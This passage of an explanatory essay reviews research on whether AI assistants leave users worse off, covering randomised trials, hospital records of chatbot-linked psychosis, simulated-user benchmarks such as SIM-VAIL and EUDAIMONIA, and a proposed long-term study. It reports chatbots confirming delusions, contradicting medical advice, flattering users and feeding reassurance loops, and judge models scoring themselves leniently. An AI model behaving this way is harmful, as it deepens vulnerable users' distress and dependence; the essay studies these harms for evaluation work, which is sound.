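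No number of comparisons between individual replies would reveal the harm to the nurse, because each reply she gets is as good as the best alternative when judged alone. An evaluator has to follow the whole series of replies and then measure something about the person, such as how often she asks or how she copes on a night without the assistant. For a student, the equivalent is an exam without the tool. Improving individual replies could even harm the nurse more, since a kinder and more convincing answer would bring more relief and so give her a stronger reason to ask again.

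## How often users of assistants get worse

Nobody yet knows the base rate of worsening among assistant users, meaning the share of a defined group who get worse in a defined period. To calculate it, a researcher would choose a group, such as adults who began using an assistant for personal worries in January, and measure how they were doing at the start and again in April. To find out how much of any worsening the assistant had caused, she would also need a comparison group of similar people who used no assistant or a different one.

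Several randomised trials have had most of these elements, but they report the average change in each group rather than how many people got worse. Studies of severe cases do count people, but nobody measured those people before they started using a chatbot.

### Trials lasting several weeks

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT. Researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to type or to talk with one of two voices, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

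The differences between the assigned groups were tiny. People assigned personal topics were about 0.03 points lonelier, on a scale from 1 to 4, than those who chose their own topics, but slightly less dependent on the chatbot. People who used voice were 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than those who typed. These comparisons aren't purely randomised, because the researchers adjusted them for time spent with the chatbot, which depended on the assignment, since voice users talked for longer. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) summarises the trial as finding no significant effect of the assigned conditions.

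People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This is a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk. The researchers accounted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone whose partner left in the second week could have become lonelier and therefore talked to ChatGPT more. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and saw less of other people. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes, because no group went without a chatbot.

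*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) varied the chatbot's behaviour more precisely, by altering the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1, so that it acted either warmer and keener on a relationship or colder and more formal. 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either emotional topics or UK policy.

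The relationship-seeking versions had no discernible effect on emotional health, a combined score for depression, anxiety and wellbeing. The estimated effect was zero, with a plausible range of 0.05 standard deviations either way. People who discussed emotional topics ended up 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who discussed policy. But the emotional-topics group did about as well as a separate group of 1,506 people who had just one conversation, while the policy group did slightly better. Emotional conversations may therefore have deprived people of a benefit without harming them, though people were not randomly assigned to have one conversation or a month of them.

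On a scale from 0 to 100, participants in the first session rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. A developer who collected ratings only at the start would have overestimated how much people would like a warm assistant later.

Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of participants came to like the chatbot less but want it more, as measured by sadness when conversations ended. They call this pattern a sign of dependency. The share is less alarming than it sounds, because 28% would show the pattern if the two changes were unrelated. Wanting rose in about 68% of participants, and liking fell in about 41%. The randomised comparison is more informative. For every 23 people assigned to a relationship-seeking version instead of a colder one, about one more person showed the pattern. The researchers call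 this figure of 23 the "number needed to harm", but "harm" here means the pattern itself, not worse health.

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o once for 20 minutes. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships, 75% later said they had followed its advice. Yet they had no significant long-term gain in wellbeing over people who had a casual conversation. Users' willingness to act on advice is therefore another poor measure of whether it helps them.

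In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, which had 1,400 participants, users of a sycophantic assistant became less satisfied with their social lives. The study included a group with no AI, but that group filled in only the first and last surveys, while the researchers tracked social satisfaction in surveys during the study. The decline is therefore probably relative to people who used other assistants, not people who used none.

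*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared using the companion chatbot Replika with playing word games, for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. It found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships, but with 183 participants it would probably have missed an effect much smaller than 0.4 standard deviations. People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike said it had affected their relationships more. That measure combined helpful and harmful effects, so it is not evidence that those people got worse.

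The most favourable results come from Flourish, an app whose chatbot suggests activities such as keeping a journal or paying someone a compliment. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 American students to the app or a waiting list. After six weeks, the app users reported more positive feelings, by 0.33 standard deviations. They also gained more in resilience and belonging, and their loneliness fell faster. Their mindfulness scores stayed the same while those of the waiting-list group fell, so a study without that group would have missed this benefit. The app had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress.

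Two of the six researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third owns shares in it. The researchers acknowledge that students with the app may have felt better simply because someone had offered them support. The trial is still some evidence that a chatbot designed to send people back to their friends can help them, at least over six weeks.

| Trial | People | Length | Comparison | Average effect on users' state |
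|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | Other ways of using ChatGPT | Very small differences in loneliness |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks | Warmer or colder model; emotional or policy topics | None from warmth; −0.06 SD from emotional topics |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 | One conversation, with follow-up | Casual conversation | No significant lasting gain in wellbeing |
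| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,400 | 3 weeks | Other assistants; no AI | Lower social satisfaction with sycophancy |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 3 weeks | Word games | No significant effect on social health |
| Cachia and colleagues | 486 | 6 weeks | Waiting list | Small gains; none for depression or anxiety |

(SD stands for standard deviations.)

The main results of all six trials are averages and don't include a count of the participants who reliably deteriorated. An average near zero could hide a good deal of harm if other participants improved, as in the therapy studies that Bergin re-examined.

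Counting the individuals who get worse would help, but trials of this size would still miss a small increase. Suppose 5% of people would get reliably worse over a month anyway. With about 1,000 people in each group, as in the two topic groups in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a researcher would have a good chance of detecting a rise to 8%, but not to 6%.

### Following users without random assignment

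Companies and universities have also surveyed people who were already using chatbots by choice. These studies can last longer than most trials and include much heavier use, but they make it harder to tell what caused any change.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Using the chatbots more at the start did not directly predict lower wellbeing at the end. But people who were still heavily involved a year later reported lower wellbeing and spent less time with other people in person.

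The researchers suggest that chatbots displace human company. In their statistical model, a person whose chatbot use at follow-up was one standard deviation more intense spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others. Each standard deviation less time with others went with about 0.14 standard deviations less wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives a very small loss of wellbeing by this route, about 0.02 standard deviations.

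The order of events is also uncertain, because the researchers measured later chatbot use, time with others and final wellbeing in the same survey. Someone who became depressed during the year might have stopped seeing friends and then turned to a chatbot. The second survey missed 63% of the original group, who may have fared better or worse than those who answered it.

A study of Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support, had more positive results. Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, followed 1,284 new users for four weeks. Life satisfaction, relationships, sleep and the number of days people left home all improved, by 0.14 to 0.26 standard deviations. The researchers also checked for one possible harm, an inflated view of oneself, and found no change in how far users agreed that they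 had special abilities others lack.

Three of the four researchers list Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, as an affiliation. The study had no comparison group, and people tend to download such an app when they feel bad, so many would probably have improved without it. The study also included only people who completed both questionnaires, so it left out anyone who felt worse and deleted the app in the second week, just as therapy data can leave out clients who drop out before the final questionnaire.

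The published averages allow a rough estimate of how many of these users got worse. Average life satisfaction rose from 4.96 to 5.46 on a 0-to-10 scale, and the reported test statistic implies that individual changes had a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. If the changes follow a bell curve, about a third of users rated their lives at least one point lower after four weeks, and about one in eight rated them at least three points lower.

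Much of this is surely noise, since each score comes from a single question. Assuming that question had a reliability of 0.7, a drop would have to exceed 4 points to count as reliable, and only about 3% of users would have fallen that far. The estimate doesn't show whether Ash caused those declines, but the company already has the data to count them.

### Whether unhappy people use chatbots more

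In the ChatGPT trial, people who spent more time with the chatbot tended to have worse outcomes, while heavier users of Ash tended to have better ones. The two products may have opposite effects. Or lonely people may spend longer with ChatGPT, while people who are recovering keep using a mental health app and those who aren't give up on it. The correlations alone can't show which explanation is right.

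Diel and colleagues describe a study in which researchers surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. Among Danish high school students, bad moods and loneliness prompted the use of chatbots for social support. A meta-analysis of 21 papers, however, found that loneliness and chatbot use were linked in both directions.

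So unhappy people probably do turn to chatbots more, which explains some of the apparent harm in surveys. Chatbots may still cause harm, since a person who starts using one because she is lonely may then become lonelier. Kirk and colleagues avoided the problem of people choosing their own use by assigning the conversations in their trial. They found no sign that a month of conversations worsened average health compared with a single one, but they tested only 5 to 10 minutes of use a day. The typical Ash user in the company's study spent about 39 hours with the app in four weeks, and no trial has assigned anyone to use a chatbot that much.

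### Severe cases

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of a crisis. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) quotes the company's estimate that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania. Diel and colleagues cite another OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of users, or more than a million people, show signs of severe distress, including suicidal thoughts. If 0.15% is more than a million people, 0.07% would be roughly half a million a week.

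These are shares of people who showed signs of a problem, whether or not they got worse. Someone with a long-standing psychotic illness who mentions a delusion to ChatGPT could be included, even if the conversation did no harm or persuaded him to call his doctor. Converting a weekly figure to a yearly one also requires knowing how often the same people appear. The yearly share would be 0.07% if the same users showed signs every week, and about 3.6% if they were different people each week.

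Hospital records include a diagnosis and often some history. Bergson and colleagues searched the notes of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They looked for mentions of AI among patients with a psychotic disorder, then read the notes by hand. In 28 patients, or 0.013% of everyone who received care, chatbot use appeared to have made psychosis worse.

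Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, a higher share than among patients whose chatbot use seemed harmless. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. Doctors may also ask more about daily life when someone first becomes psychotic, which would make chatbot use more likely to appear in the notes. The researchers classified only three cases as a chatbot setting off new symptoms in a previously healthy person. In 18, it seemed to have amplified existing symptoms.

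Nobody recorded how many of the 215,712 patients used a chatbot, so the 0.013% is not a rate among chatbot users. Among the 45 patients with psychosis whose notes described their own chatbot use, the share with apparent harm is 62%. That is not a reliable rate among users either, because doctors are much more likely to note chatbot use when the chatbot confirmed a delusion than when the patient used it for something ordinary, such as finding a recipe.

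Bergson and colleagues say their estimate agrees with OpenAI's figures. Their estimate is close to OpenAI's 0.01%, but the similarity is probably a coincidence, because OpenAI's figure is a share of messages and theirs is a share of patients over more than three years.

Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard describe a similar search in Denmark in *Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbot Use Among Patients With Mental Illness*. According to Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, they searched more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 common misspellings, and found 126 patients. Chatbot use appeared to have harmed 38 of them, including 11 whose delusions got worse. A few had used chatbots compulsively to relieve the intrusive thoughts of obsessive-compulsive disorder, which resembles the nurse's habit. Another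 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness.

The 38 patients are about 0.07% of the total, the same as OpenAI's weekly figure for psychosis and mania, but the two figures measure different things. Doctors did not routinely ask about chatbots, so the search probably missed many cases. Aarhus University quotes Østergaard as calling the cases found "the tip of the iceberg". Some of the 38 might also have got worse without a chatbot, and the researchers say the study does not establish a causal link.

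Reports on single patients describe the conversations in more detail, but often include several possible causes of the patient's decline. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice during an episode they attribute to drugs. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports on a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot that suggested she had supernatural powers, but who also arrived at hospital with a fever after a week without sleep.

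Diel and colleagues looked for research on any kind of mental health harm from chatbots and found 119 articles. Only seven were about psychosis, and six of those were theoretical. Of the 36 on dependence, 19 were surveys at a single point in time. One survey in the review classified 76% of 1,000 users as mildly to moderately dependent, but researchers have not checked such questionnaires against clinical diagnoses. Diel and colleagues conclude that it is unclear how often most of the proposed harms occur or how much they affect users. They deliberately left out studies of benefits, so their review can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good.

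### What the published figures count

Several of these percentages look alike, but they have different denominators and cover different periods:

| Figure | Share of what | What had to happen | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (OpenAI) | Messages | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | Not stated |
| 0.07% (OpenAI) | Active users | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | One week |
| 0.013% (Bergson and colleagues) | Mental health patients | Notes link chatbot use to worse psychosis | Over three years |
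| 0.07% (Danish records) | Psychiatric patients | Notes suggest harm from chatbot use | Nearly three years |
| 23% (Kirk and colleagues) | Trial participants | Wanted the chatbot more, liked it less | Four weeks |

Sharma and colleagues found severe potential to distort reality in 0.076% of conversations. One person can have hundreds of conversations a year. If each carried an independent 0.076% risk, someone with 300 of them would have about a 20% chance of at least one such conversation. If the risk were concentrated in a few people, nearly everyone else's chance would be close to zero. The rate per conversation is consistent with both cases, and a person who had such a conversation may not have got worse.

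These figures cannot be compared with the 5% to 10% of adults who get worse in therapy trials. Researchers calculated that rate from people's scores at the start and end of treatment, but the chatbot figures come from signs in messages, doctors' notes or changes in attachment.

Even a proper deterioration rate for assistant users would be hard to compare with the rate for therapy clients. Therapy clients tend to improve somewhat even without help, while most assistant users are probably about as likely to get worse as to get better. A harmless assistant could therefore have a higher rate of apparent deterioration than a harmless therapy, and if both rates were 5%, the assistant might be doing less harm.

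Fang, Kirk, Cachia and their colleagues already scored each participant in their trials before and after several weeks of use. Publishing how many people in each group got reliably worse would give the first rough rates for chatbot users, although only for light use over four to six weeks.

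## Testing whole conversations with simulated users

A trial takes weeks, and a company may replace the model under test before the results arrive. Researchers also cannot ethically ask people in a crisis to talk to an assistant that might make them worse. Researchers can instead have a language model play the user. A simulated user can hold hundreds of conversations within days, and nobody gets hurt if the assistant answers badly.

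### How SIM-VAIL works

*Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduced SIM-VAIL, a test of this kind for conversations about mental health. *Nature Medicine* published the paper's final version in August 2026, according to *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* (Becker's Behavioral Health). The journal's *Peer Review File* gives the final numbers and describes several experiments the researchers added for the reviewers.

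The researchers first wrote 30 user profiles. Each combines one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, OCD or a strong fear of abandonment) with one of six aims, such as having a belief confirmed, getting permission for something risky or finding reassurance. One profile describes a depressed user who has been cancelling plans, skipping therapy and repeatedly checking whether it is all right to take a break from life.

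Claude Sonnet 4.5 then played each user in conversations with nine chatbots, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Chatbots answer differently each time, so the researchers ran every pairing three times, for a total of 810 conversations. Each conversation ended after 10 turns, or earlier if the model playing the user judged the test complete. The median length was eight turns.

Language models also acted as judges and scored the transcripts from 1 to 10 on 13 scales. One scale measures how concerning the chatbot's behaviour is overall. Most of the others cover specific risks, such as reinforcing a false belief, encouraging dependence or feeding a cycle of reassurance. The judges scored each conversation as a whole and each turn separately, producing more than 90,000 turn ratings. When rating a turn, the judge saw only one user message and the reply to it.

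To check these ratings, the researchers paid 27 doctors to rate 375 single exchanges, without telling them which chatbot had replied or how the judge had scored it. The doctors' ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.49, compared with 0.41 between two doctors who rated the same exchange. If each doctor's rating consists of a shared opinion plus independent error, the judge's correlation with the average of a large panel of doctors would be about 0.77 (0.49 / √0.41). The doctors found the simulated user's message plausible or genuine in 80% of their ratings.

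But the doctors never saw a whole conversation, so their ratings support the scores for single turns but not the account of how risk develops over a conversation. Only a psychiatrist on the research team rated whole conversations, covering a third of the 810 conversations. The psychiatrist's ratings agreed well with the judge's, at 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

Scores also depend on the judge. When four of the tested chatbots acted as judges, each scored its own conversations lower than the other three did, by 0.9 points on average. The main judge of whole conversations, Claude Opus 4.5, was not among the nine chatbots tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which judged single turns and also played the users, was one of the nine, but it favoured itself by only about 0.2 points.

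### Four patterns of risk

Concerning behaviour usually built up over several turns. Weilnhammer and colleagues grouped the conversations by how their scores changed from turn to turn and found four patterns. In low-risk conversations, the scores hardly rose. In gradual escalation, they climbed throughout. In early escalation, they jumped after the first turn and stayed high. In recovery, they rose and then fell.

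The invented scores below show why the order matters:

| Pattern | Scores for eight turns | Average | Last turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 1, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Gradual escalation | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 4.5 | 8 |
| Early escalation | 1, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Recovery | 2, 5, 7, 8, 6, 4, 2, 2 | 4.5 | 2 |

Average scores don't distinguish the last three conversations, although one ends at its worst point and another has nearly returned to normal. A test of only the opening replies would find little wrong with any of the four. In the real data, the average turn score correlated at 0.87 with the score for the whole conversation, so the average is a reasonable measure of how much went wrong. But it doesn't show whether the conversation was getting better or worse when it ended, which matters a good deal if the user comes back the next day.

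The number of patterns is partly the researchers' choice. Some conversations had also stopped early, and a reviewer asked whether the chatbots might have recovered if those conversations had continued. When the researchers extended them to 10 turns, the average score for whole conversations rose slightly, by 0.23 points, and 83.5% of conversations kept their original pattern.

Averages over users hide differences too. Scores were highest for users with psychosis or mania and lowest for those with OCD. But users with OCD also got concerning replies when they sought closeness with the chatbot or help with a risky plan. Grok 3 and Grok 4 did much worse with mania than with other conditions. Except for Grok, newer chatbots were generally safer than older ones, but all nine date from 2025 or earlier.

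The nurse most resembles a user with OCD who wants reassurance. OCD had the lowest scores of the five vulnerabilities, and reassurance had the lowest of the six aims. The chatbots may have handled such users well, or the judges may have missed the harm. The doctors' instructions give some reason to suspect that the judges missed it. In their example of a *safe* reply, a user is frightened by thoughts about stabbing a girlfriend, and the chatbot explains that such distress suggests the opposite of wanting to do it, then recommends a therapist. The reply is accurate and kind, but it is also reassurance, and someone who sees only that reply cannot tell whether the user has already received it 30 times.

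Rising scores do not prove that the chatbot and the user were making each other worse. A reviewer pointed out that a chatbot might escalate with a distressed user whatever the user wrote. The researchers therefore revisited about 500 conversations in which a reply had scored 7 or more. When they made the user's preceding message calmer, the chatbot's reply became less concerning. In a separate experiment, they replaced the chatbot's reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. Its next replies scored about 0.7 points lower than in the original version, and the fifth scored about 0.4 points lower.

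That is a modest effect on a 10-point scale. It fits what Mehta and colleagues found in real users' logs, that a chatbot's earlier agreement helps keep it agreeing. The effect is much weaker evidence about people, because the model playing the user still had instructions to push towards the same goal.

The researchers also tested the models without memory and other features that the consumer products have. An assistant that remembers the nurse's earlier questions might notice the habit, or it might get better at soothing her.

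### Other ways to supply the user's side

Psychosis-bench, which Yeung and colleagues published in 2025, covers one condition in more depth. It has 16 scenarios of 12 turns each, in which the user's ideas become more delusional or dangerous. A judge scores whether the chatbot brings the user back to reality, goes along with the delusion or amplifies it. The judge also tracks whether the chatbot helps with anything harmful and how often it suggests getting help. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) shows these scores turn by turn. The better chatbots offered help earlier and kept offering it.

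In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) started from 18 reported cases in which a chatbot seemed to have contributed to severe harm, such as a suicide or a psychotic episode. They varied the user's age, sex and income and wrote five versions for each combination, which gave 2,160 scenarios. The simulated user's messages follow clinical descriptions of how each condition gets worse. Running the scenarios with four models produced 8,640 conversations, averaging about 18 turns each.

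Another model classified 37% of the replies as making harm more likely, 53% as making it less likely and 10% as neutral. The researchers built every scenario from a case that had ended badly, so the 37% is not an estimate for ordinary use. That model also classified each reply without seeing the conversation before it, so the test still rates long conversations turn by turn.

*EUDAIMONIA* tests models on messages that real people sent to ChatGPT, some of them rewritten, and checks the replies against rules such as not flattering users and not claiming to have feelings. Among models released in September 2026, Grok 4.7 failed 13.8% of the checks on opening replies, GPT-6 Astra 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 28.6%. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed about 34%, estimated from its results on the original and rewritten messages. Grok 3, released 19 months before Grok 4.7, failed 67.3%, so companies can reduce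 this behaviour quickly.

The version that covers these models tests later turns with 229 recorded conversations of two to five turns. Grok 4.7 failed 20.1% of the checks on these conversations, and GPT-6 Astra failed 24.0%. These rates are higher partly because a model fails a check if any of its replies breaks the rule. The models ranked in broadly similar order, but Claude Opus 4.7 fell from fifth to 11th and Claude Opus 4.6 from sixth to 14th, mainly because they flattered users and imitated casual human speech more often in these conversations.

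Recorded messages are realistic, but they don't change in response to the model being tested. At each turn, the model continues from ChatGPT's original replies instead of its own, so its earlier lapses can't build up.

| Test | Source of the user's messages | Length | What the judge scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIM-VAIL | A model that responds to the chatbot | Up to 10 turns | Each turn alone, and the whole conversation |
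| Psychosis-bench | 16 scenarios about delusions | 12 turns | Delusion, harm and offers of help over time |
| Archiwaranguprok and colleagues | Scenarios built from 18 reported cases | About 18 turns | Each reply without its history |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Messages to ChatGPT, some rewritten | 1 to 5 turns | Each reply against fixed rules |

Companies also run multi-turn tests, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra. Morrin describes an earlier test, published by OpenAI in October 2025, that used conversations of up to 40 turns about suicide and self-harm. The August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the conversation grew longer, while the October version stayed more stable. A test that stopped after a few turns would have missed most of that difference. In December 2025, Anthropic published results from conversations of apparently 15 turns, but it reported only overall rates, which do not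 show when a model began to fail.

### Scoring the path and measuring the person

Morrin argues that most safety tests check for harm in the wrong place, a final reply that often comes after only one or a few turns. The spirals that clinicians see can take hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. A user can also lose sleep, use the chatbot compulsively or withdraw from other people without the chatbot ever giving an unsafe reply. Morrin compares the usual approach to an alcohol programme that helps only people who already have jaundice.

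Researchers could instead evaluate the whole dialogue. They would report when a chatbot first confirms a false belief, whether it later corrects itself, and how long its warnings last. They could also measure how many turns usually pass before the first sign of high risk. Short tests would still be useful, but researchers would need to compare them with much longer conversations to see what the short tests miss.

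Morrin also warns that even a complete transcript does not reveal a person's mental state. A calm person and a highly agitated one can write much the same words. Some of the patients at greatest risk say the least, and some whose thoughts seem wildly disordered are no danger to anyone. Researchers should therefore ask people after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider contrary evidence and how strongly they want to continue. They should also find out later how those people slept.

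A simulated user can answer all of these questions except the last, but its answers are a model's predictions of what such a person would report.

### Whether a simulated user can reveal harm

A high score in SIM-VAIL means that a judge rated the reply as risky. Because the users are simulated, the score can't show that the reply harmed anyone.

Role-play with human actors has the same problem. Morrin points out that medical schools assess trainee doctors over whole interviews with actors, which is a good way to see how trainees talk to patients. But Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) say in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* that no study has shown that such assessments can detect or predict deterioration or harm from treatment. Reviews have found only sparse, mixed evidence that people who do well with role-played patients get better results with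 real ones.

Steenstra and colleagues try to address this by giving the simulated patient an inner state that changes. They created 15 patients with alcohol problems, each played by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each patient's state consists of ten scores from 1 to 5, including hopelessness, craving and confidence in being able to stay sober. After every message from the chatbot, Gemini interprets it from the patient's point of view, updates the scores, explains the change, chooses a way of coping and then replies. For example, a patient who believes nothing can help may hear advice to stop drinking as an impossible demand, which raises the patient's hopelessness score from 4 to 5.

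The patient has up to four weekly sessions and fills in a recovery questionnaire before each one. Between sessions, a model writes a journal of the patient's week and decides whether anything bad happened, such as a relapse, a lost friendship or a suicide. The design therefore has a simulated outcome measure, and it has a comparison group of patients who read a self-help booklet. Each condition in the table covers 30 simulated courses of treatment:

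| What the patient used | Harmful events | Suicides |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT without special instructions | 217 | 3 |
| Gemini with therapy instructions | 262 | 1 |
| Character.AI's "Psychologist" | 268 | 4 |
| ChatGPT with therapy instructions | 362 | 1 |
| Self-help booklet | 489 | 4 |

ChatGPT had more harmful events with therapy instructions than without them, which a developer would probably not have guessed. A deliberately cruel chatbot was also tested, and every simulated patient left it after one session. Those patients had fewer recorded self-harm crises than Character.AI's, probably because they left too soon to have one. Real therapy data can mislead in the same way when clients drop out.

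The numbers are hard to believe. The table includes 13 suicides in 150 courses of treatment, or nearly 9% within about a month, which is far above any realistic rate for people with alcohol problems. The booklet's readers had about 16 harmful events each. The model is told to pick plausible harmful events from a list of ten kinds, which may make it more likely to find some. The ranking of the chatbots could still be right even if the totals are much too high, but that would need separate evidence.

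In one of two checks, Steenstra and colleagues had each simulated patient fill in standard clinical questionnaires. The answers matched the assigned traits well, with a correlation of 0.97 for hopelessness. But the model playing the patient had been given a description of the patient and the starting numbers, so the match mainly shows that it can turn a description into consistent answers. The check doesn't test whether a message that raises a simulated patient's hopelessness would also raise a real person's.

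Nine reviewers, six professionals and three graduate students, read transcripts and journals and rated the simulated patients' realism at 3.77 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. They found the events between sessions especially convincing but some of the dialogue artificial. One reviewer described two AIs stuck in a loop, arguing over a metaphor, so some of the downward spirals may come from two models talking to each other.

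Neither check compared the simulated patients' outcomes with those of real patients. A simulated patient's relapse after a bad session can be convincing even if the simulation is wrong about how often such relapses happen or which chatbot makes them more likely.

A simulated nurse would have the same weakness. If her profile specifies that reassurance makes her ask again, she will ask again, and the profile will have built in the effect the test was meant to find. If the profile leaves this out, the model playing her will rely on whatever it has learned about anxious people. Either way, the conversation can show how an assistant responds to her 50th question, but not whether its first 49 answers made her more anxious.

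Researchers could test simulated users against completed trials. They would give a model descriptions of the participants at the start of a trial, simulate a month with each version of the assistant and compare the predicted changes with the real ones. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, for instance, a warmer chatbot had no discernible effect on emotional health, so a simulation that predicted serious harm from it would have failed the test.

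## Following real users over time

To find out whether assistants leave people worse off, researchers have to measure the same real users more than once, because simulated users have no real changes to report, such as how well they have slept over several months. A few companies and universities have begun to run such studies.

### Who follows users now

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), published on 2 December, relates Claude users' wellbeing to how they use the assistant. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*, reports that the company surveyed 2,192 people in March and reached 624 of them again in September. Participants rated their life satisfaction, relationships, self-knowledge and sense of capability. Life satisfaction barely changed, but sense of capability fell by 0.09 points on a five-point scale, and by 0.27 among people aged 18 to 24.

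An average fall of 0.09 could mean that nearly everyone felt slightly less able, or that 9% of people dropped a full point and the rest stayed the same. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether Claude contributed to the fall. Anthropic points out that many young people start school or a new job in September, and that rising use of Claude did not explain the fall. Only 28% of the March group answered the second survey. Anthropic also wrote its own questions, although Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers, said that using validated ones would have been "fairly easy".

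The time people spent on Claude.ai had almost no relation to any of the four ratings, so tracking it may be a poor way for companies to find users in trouble. People who used AI deliberately rather than out of habit scored higher on all four, but the correlation with life satisfaction was only 0.17, which means deliberate use accounts for about 3% of the differences in life satisfaction between people.

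OpenAI regularly studies its users' behaviour. Its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) shows that people use ChatGPT more often and for a wider range of tasks over time, but we can't tell from this how they are doing. The company did measure loneliness and dependence in its four-week trial with MIT, and in August 2025 it said it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness.

Outside researchers have also had some access to company data. In spring 2026, Anthropic let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, design their own studies of Claude conversations. Anthropic drew about 250,000 conversations for each group. Claude answered the researchers' questions about every conversation, and the researchers saw only the resulting categories and percentages. They were free to publish results that Anthropic disliked. But they studied conversations rather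 than following people over time, so they could not have seen anyone get worse.

Public bodies have mostly made recommendations. *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that the World Health Organization published the conclusions of an expert workshop in March 2026. The experts wanted governments and companies to track long-term outcomes, such as emotional dependence, for general-purpose assistants as well as mental health products. In October, the AI Psychological Research Coalition, made up of academics and campaign groups, named seven research priorities and promised shared research infrastructure. Neither plan would by itself show how many users got worse.

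### A trial that took the assistant away

A Stanford trial is the closest model for evaluating ordinary use. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for practical tasks, to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked each person's account for messages sent from other devices. Participants filled in five surveys and 11 short daily questionnaires, and many answered another survey two weeks later.

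People who went two weeks without AI became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and met others in person more often. At the follow-up, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. The two weeks without AI had no significant effect on mood or general wellbeing. Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues instead of asking an AI. Rating individual replies could not have revealed the effect on loneliness, because a recipe from ChatGPT would have been good too.

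The participants knew which group they were in, and all of them had said they would give up AI for $40 a week. People who depend heavily on an assistant may have refused. Participants in the two-week group could earn about $102 and the others about $28, which may be why 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey but only 74% of the others did. Zhao and colleagues used two statistical methods to adjust for the missing answers and got similar results, but these methods can't fully correct for people who left for reasons nobody recorded.

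Like the earlier trials, this one reported averages. About 250 people finished in each group, so the trial was likely to detect a rise in deterioration only if the rate went from 5% to about 12% or more.

### A proposed evaluation

The following design is a proposal. Researchers have tried most of its parts separately, but nobody seems to have published a study that combines them.

A company would invite a random sample of adult users and explain what it wanted to measure and why. Those who agreed would answer a validated questionnaire and then, every day for a week, a few short questions about sleep, worry, time with other people and how they were coping. A computer would then randomly assign each person to one of two versions of the assistant for three months. One could be the current version, and the other might answer a worried user's question the first few times, then acknowledge the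 worry and suggest something other than asking again.

Participants would answer the short questions weekly until the last week of the trial, then daily. They would repeat the full questionnaire at the end and again three months later. The physician Eric Topol argued for long studies when he spoke to Axios in 2025, saying that short-term relief from anxiety is not the goal.

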